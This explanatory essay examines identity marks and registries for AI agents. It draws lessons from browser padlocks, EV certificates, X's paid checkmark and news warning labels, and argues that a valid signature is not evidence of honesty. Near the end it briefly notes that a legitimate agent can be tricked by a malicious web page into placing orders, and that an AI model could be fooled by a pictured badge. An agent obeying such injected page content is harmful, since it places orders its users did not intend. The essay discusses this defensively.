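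So Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rules, overstates them when it calls them an irrevocable block on users' choice of software. But the concessions do little for a volunteer developer who has 5,000 users and won't show Google an ID. That is far over the 50-device limit, so each user would have to go through the advanced flow. Many won't, especially if the warnings make an honest app look like malware.

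Google says that registered apps account for over 99% of Android installs worldwide. Pogorelec notes that the small remainder still matters to the developers of those apps. Because the figure counts installs, one popular app can outweigh thousands of obscure ones, so it doesn't show how many developers haven't registered. It also doesn't show whether the rules reduce harm, because malware could be a tiny share of installs and still do a lot of damage. The rules have been enforced for only about two months in four countries, so it is too early to tell.

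### Cheaper for the honest, costlier for the rest

A free basic identity is the simplest way to avoid driving out small operators. In the worked example, if identification cost nothing and required no audit, all 1,100 operators would join and 9.1% of the tier would be dishonest, the same share as in the whole population. Membership alone would give a site no reason to trust an operator, but the site could still keep a record of each operator's behaviour. Web Bot Auth is already close to a free basic identity, but a registry that traced each agent to a legal person would cost more to run and to join.

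If the audit were also free, rejected applicants could keep trying. If each dishonest operator in the example applied five times, and each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, about 67 of the 100 would get in and make up 6.3% of the tier. The registry would have to recognise returning applicants or make them wait.

Whether dishonest operators apply also depends on when the registry charges its fee. According to Edelman, TRUSTe earned a fee for each site it certified and nothing for those it turned away. Under that arrangement, a dishonest operator risks nothing by applying. If the registry in the example charged $800 only to successful applicants, all 100 dishonest operators would apply and 20 would get in, making up 9.1% of the tier. If it charged every applicant, no dishonest operators would apply.

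A refundable deposit could do better still. Suppose each applicant deposits $800, which the registry keeps if it finds fraud, and tying up that money costs them $40. About 960 honest operators would join. A dishonest applicant would have a 20% chance of gaining $2,000 and an 80% chance of losing $800, so would lose money on average. But small operators would still have to find $800, and a registry that wrongly kept an honest applicant's deposit would do serious harm.

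Any audit will make some mistakes of this kind. If it also rejected 10% of honest applicants in the case where applying costs just over $400, fewer would find it worth applying, and about 500 would end up in the tier instead of 600. Thorough audits are also slow. BBBOnline had a backlog, had issued only 631 privacy certificates, and eventually closed that programme to new applicants.

Under graded requirements, only the operators who could do the most damage face expensive checks. Android, for example, limits the number of devices each free account can reach, which limits the harm an unverified developer can do. A criminal who wanted an app on 50,000 phones would need 1,000 free accounts, so the limit works only if Google can stop people from opening accounts in bulk. Similarly, a website could require an audit only for agents that move large sums, which would spare the operator of the train-timetable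 agent the expense.

Auditors also need a reason to be strict. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for negligent approvals and having them or a regulator publish complaints, so that outsiders could see which problems the certifiers ignored. Liability would raise the price of certification, though, and small operators would bear some of the increase unless larger ones paid more.

Revoking identities quickly adds much less to honest operators' costs than auditing them at the start. Suppose a dishonest operator would earn $2,000 evenly over ten months. If the registry revoked its identity after one month, it would make only $200, so a $200 fee would leave it with no profit even without an audit. But revocation would do little against an operator that could steal the $2,000 on the first day.

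## False assurance from padlocks, certificates and paid checkmarks

An identity scheme can do harm even if its registry keeps out most dishonest operators, because people may trust its mark too much. A mark usually certifies something narrow, such as who controls a domain, but people often take it to mean that the holder is honest. TRUSTe's seal covered a site's privacy policy, but many visitors probably took it as approval of the whole site.

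Attackers can exploit that difference. They have most to gain from a mark with easy checks and a good reputation, because the checks determine how hard the mark is to get and the reputation determines how much they can profit from it. Marks on AI agents are too new to have much of a record, but browsers and social networks have shown people similar marks for years.

### The padlock

Browsers began showing a padlock in the 1990s when a site used encryption. To get the padlock, a site needs a certificate, and the most common kind goes to anyone who can prove control of a domain name. The padlock means outsiders can't read or alter what passes between the visitor and the domain in the address bar. It doesn't show who owns that domain or what the owner will do with a visitor's card number.

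Few people give the padlock only its intended meaning. *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022) reports a Google study of 1,880 people in which 11% did. Another 59% gave it that meaning along with broader ones, and 30% gave it only other meanings. About half (51%) thought it meant they could safely enter data on the site.

The participants also imagined ordering plants from a web shop they had never used. Some saw the shop with a padlock, and others saw it with a different icon or none. In the padlock group, 44% mentioned the padlock when judging the shop, and 89% of those would have ordered, compared with 69% of the rest. In the group with no icon, 26% mentioned that the padlock was missing, and only 17% of those would have ordered, compared with 61% of the rest. These figures imply that about 78% of people would have ordered with the padlock and about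 50% with no icon.

Some of that caution made sense, since a missing padlock usually meant outsiders might be able to read the customer's card number. But a fraudulent plant shop could get a padlock as easily as an honest shop could.

Many fraudsters encrypted their sites, so browsers showed a padlock on those too. In late 2017, the security company PhishLabs found encryption on about a quarter of phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal login details. By the first quarter of 2021 its figure was 82.7%, as von Zezschwitz and colleagues note. If 95% of honest sites also had a padlock, seeing one would have reduced the odds that a site was a phishing site by only 13%. A missing padlock would still have been a useful warning, because it would have multiplied those odds by about 3.5.

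Google announced in May 2023 that Chrome would replace the padlock with an icon of two sliders. *An Update on the Lock Icon* explained that nearly all phishing sites now used encryption, encryption had become normal, and people still misunderstood the padlock. Chrome kept its "Not secure" warning for unencrypted sites. The sliders also kept much of the padlock's usefulness as a button. When von Zezschwitz and colleagues asked people where they would click to learn more about a shop's security, 40% clicked on the sliders and 50% on the padlock, but only 16% clicked in the same place when there was no icon.

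### A company's name in the address bar

Certificate authorities had tried to fix the padlock's main weakness much earlier with extended validation (EV) certificates, which browsers began to support around 2007. An EV certificate shows which legally registered company controls a domain. The company pays extra and waits days or weeks while the authority checks its details. For sites with EV certificates, browsers displayed the company's name beside the web address or turned the address bar green. A criminal could copy a bank's page exactly, but wasn't supposed to be able to get an EV certificate in the bank's name.

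In *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007) asked 27 people to classify 12 web pages as genuine or fake. One group saw the green address bar after reading the browser's help file about it, another saw it without an explanation, and a third never saw it. The green bar didn't help people spot either of the two main kinds of fake. One used look-alike addresses such as bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of a w, and fooled people 48% of the time when the browser gave no warning. The other showed a fake browser window inside the page, with its own address bar, and 63% of people accepted it.

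People who had read the help file were more likely to accept both genuine and fake pages. The file also described the browser's phishing warnings, and several readers assumed that every fake page would trigger one, so they trusted pages that showed no warning. With only about nine people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the green bar. But the participants knew they were looking for fakes, so the bar was more likely to help them than it would be in ordinary browsing.

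*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result from a much larger test, which compared millions of Chrome users who could see the company name with millions who couldn't. Over two weeks, people submitted forms on EV sites at practically the same rate with the name (43.45%) and without it (43.49%). They also let Chrome fill in their card details about equally often. One of the 20 most popular EV sites got fewer visits when Chrome hid the name, so the name may have mattered in a few places. But all the sites were genuine, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that a missing name might make people more suspicious if the web address also looked wrong.

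Even people who read the name could have been misled. The researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in a different US state from the well-known payments company, then got an EV certificate for it. The total cost was about $177, according to his *Extended Validation Is Broken*. Another researcher got a certificate for a company called "Identity Verified", so browsers would have displayed those words next to the address. Neither certificate contained a false statement. Legitimate sites could be confusing too, because visitors to the budgeting site mint.com saw the name of its owner, Intuit.

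The country code beside the company name could have exposed a look-alike company registered abroad. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,242 people a login page for PayPal or HSBC, sometimes with the wrong country code. No more than 8% of any group noticed anything odd about the code, and people felt about equally comfortable logging in regardless of which code they saw.

Safari had already stopped displaying the company name, and Chrome and Firefox moved it out of the address bar in autumn 2019. *Root Causes 32* (2019), a podcast from the certificate seller Sectigo, called the change paradoxical, because university research had just found that sites with EV certificates were much less likely to be involved in phishing or malware. But an EV certificate could be good evidence about a site and still not protect visitors who never looked at the company name. Criminals also had little reason to pay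 for a name that nobody read. If people had started to rely on the name, more criminals might have followed Carroll's example.

### X's paid checkmark

Twitter introduced its blue checkmark in 2009 to stop people from impersonating celebrities. Before giving an account the checkmark, Twitter confirmed that it belonged to the person or organisation it named. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X), the company began giving the same checkmark to anyone who paid $7.99 a month.

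Impersonators bought Twitter's paid checkmark immediately. According to a decision by the European Commission (2026), they posed as public figures including Donald Trump and LeBron James, and as companies including the drug maker Eli Lilly. Twitter suspended sales after two days. When it resumed them in December, subscribers needed a confirmed phone number and an account at least 90 days old. These rules made crude impersonation harder, but X still gave the checkmark to anonymous accounts. The Commission estimated that X's staff spent an average of no more than 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application.

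The checkmark looked almost the same as before, and a pop-up still called the account "verified". In a 2023 survey by Xiao, Wang and colleagues that the Commission cites, more than half of respondents wrongly believed that the checkmark still required proof of identity. X acknowledged in its risk assessment that some users might make this mistake and let such accounts unduly influence their civic beliefs, but it told the Commission it had not researched how users understood the checkmark. Fabbri (2026) points out in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that users had to get through three clicks, a pop-up and a separate help page to find the explanation.

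In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for the checkmark and two other breaches. The law doesn't require platforms to verify their users, as Poland's telecoms regulator, UKE, noted in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025). The checkmark broke the law because it suggested that X had verified them. X could presumably have sold subscribers a badge with a different design and name.

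X has since changed the wording but kept the badge. By July 2026 it was calling these users "premium" instead of "verified", according to AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). X's help page about the change for users in the European Economic Area says that a blue checkmark doesn't mean X has checked the account holder's ID, but adds that it is "business as usual". People who learned the checkmark's old meaning over 13 years may not notice that a word in a pop-up has changed.

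X is still challenging the fine in court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, arguing that the Commission had overreached by regulating American companies outside its jurisdiction. The court could therefore annul the fine for reasons unrelated to whether the checkmark misled anyone.

A mark can also hurt its honest holders once people realise it is unreliable. *Why so skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 757 people on the seals that websites display. When people thought a seal was unreliable or doubted the organisation behind it, they became more sceptical of it. Sceptical people then tended to suspect the website of trying to manipulate them, and trusted it less. A carelessly run agent registry could leave honest operators with a mark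 that makes customers wary.

### What people infer from a missing mark

Marking some things can also make people trust the unmarked ones more. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. People who saw no fact-checkers' warnings would have considered sharing 29.8% of false headlines. When some false headlines had warnings, people would have considered sharing 16.1% of those, but 36.2% of the false headlines without warnings. They apparently assumed that fact-checkers had checked the unmarked headlines and found nothing wrong.

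Warnings can still reduce the total if they cover enough false headlines. If fact-checkers mark a share f of them, people would consider sharing

16.1f + 36.2(1 − f)

percent of all false headlines. This is below 29.8% once f is above about 32%. The true threshold may be lower, because people are less likely to draw conclusions from a missing warning if they rarely see one.

The effect doesn't always appear. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020) found that warnings on some headlines didn't change how accurate people thought the others were. But Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2024) warn in *Labeling AI-Generated Content* that if platforms label only some AI-made content, people may assume the rest is authentic. Those who want to deceive people are also the least likely to label their own content.

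Labels on AI agents could lead people to take unlabelled agents for human beings. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 sellers, of whom 600 are people and 400 are agents, and 20 of the agents are fraudulent. The marketplace labels every agent that identifies itself. If 80% of the 380 honest agents do so and none of the fraudulent ones do, 304 sellers get the label. People make up 86% of the 696 unlabelled sellers, so a buyer is right to think that an unlabelled seller is probably human. But all 20 fraudulent agents are unlabelled too, and they make up 2.9% of that group, compared with 2% of all sellers. A buyer would therefore be wrong to take less care with an unlabelled seller because it seems human.

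Buyers who assume that every agent has a label are further from the truth when few agents identify themselves. At the 2.3% rate that Arkose found, the marketplace would label only nine sellers as agents. About 61% of the unlabeled sellers would be people, but these buyers would think all of them were.

Pennycook and colleagues found that when fact-checkers also marked some true headlines as true, people stopped giving extra credit to the unmarked ones, presumably because they realised that nobody had checked them. A marketplace could likewise give a separate mark to sellers who had proved they were people. But this would require many people to hand over personal information, and some have good reasons not to. Labelling the remaining sellers "not checked" would be easier and might have much of the same effect.

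### What the padlock achieved

The encryption behind the padlock protects everyone who visits a site, including people who misunderstand the icon or have never noticed it. In November 2017, about 65% of the pages that Firefox loaded were encrypted, up from 45% at the end of 2016. By 2023, according to Google, over 95% of the pages loaded in Chrome on Windows were encrypted. A thief on a café's network can now read far less of what other customers send.

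The padlock was probably only part of the reason websites adopted encryption. Free certificates made encryption cheaper, and "Not secure" warnings gave site owners another reason to adopt it. Still, a site owner who wanted to look trustworthy by showing the padlock had to encrypt the site. A mark for agents could do similar good if operators had to publish keys and keep usable records to earn it, even if most customers misunderstood what it meant.

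Software also avoids some human mistakes. Programs check Web Bot Auth signatures, and they don't get tired or skip the check because a page looks familiar. They compare addresses character by character, so they never mistake two v's for a w. This advantage would disappear if a site left the decision to an AI model that looked at pages as people do, because a picture of a badge might fool the model too.

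### Designing a mark for agents

People will see some agents' marks, for example when a shop employee reviews an order or a buyer negotiates with a seller's agent. "Verified agent" would be a poor label because it doesn't specify what was verified. "Run by Example Ltd" is better, and adding "actions not reviewed" would make the limit clear. But a company name can also mislead, as Carroll's certificate shows. A registry would need to deal with look-alike names, perhaps by showing how long each company had been registered.

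Thompson and colleagues recommend putting more effort into active warnings about suspicious sites than into marks of approval. In their slides for the same study, they contrast a car's "check engine" light with an imaginary "engine OK" light. In the 2007 laboratory study, people accepted look-alike addresses 11% of the time when the browser warned that the page was suspicious, compared with 48% without a warning. The difference is large, but the two figures come from different addresses, so the warning may not explain all of it.

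A site that put a warning on every unidentified agent would mostly be flagging honest ones, and people would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Warnings would be more useful if the site limited them to signatures from a domain that closely resembles a famous operator's, or from an operator that other sites have recently banned.

X's experience also suggests that an issuer should retire a mark when it loosens the checks behind it. If a registry began with thorough audits and later moved to automatic approval, it would need to give the mark a new name and design, or fraudsters would benefit from the trust the audits had earned. The registry could also test the design on ordinary people before launch, which would have cost X very little compared with the fine.

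### When a rule treats "identified" as "safe"

Removing people from the check doesn't necessarily prevent false assurance, because somebody still has to decide what the software does with the result. Suppose a shop's programmer writes a rule that skips fraud review for any order with a valid signature. The software may check every signature correctly, but the programmer has made the same mistake as a person who sees a padlock and concludes that the shop is honest. Antivirus programs that skipped signed files had the same flaw. The shop's rule would let through orders from a fraudster with a new domain, a thief using someone else's account, or a legitimate agent that a malicious web page had tricked.

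A rule that lets signed orders skip fraud review can also do more damage than a careless shopper, because it applies to every signed order. If a shop gets 100,000 signed orders, 200 of them fraudulent, a review that catches 80% of fraud lets 40 fraudulent orders through. Without the review, all 200 get through. Attackers who discover this have a reason to sign their orders, so the number will probably rise.

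The shop can still use signatures to look up each operator's record, as long as it decides separately whether to release the order, based on the amount, the delivery address and whether the customer confirmed the purchase.

The name a shop's software gives to the result of a signature check can also create false assurance. If a programmer stores the result as "trusted", a colleague who later writes the refund system may approve refunds for every "trusted" agent. Storing it as "signature valid for example.com" would make the colleague decide whether a valid signature is enough reason to issue a refund.
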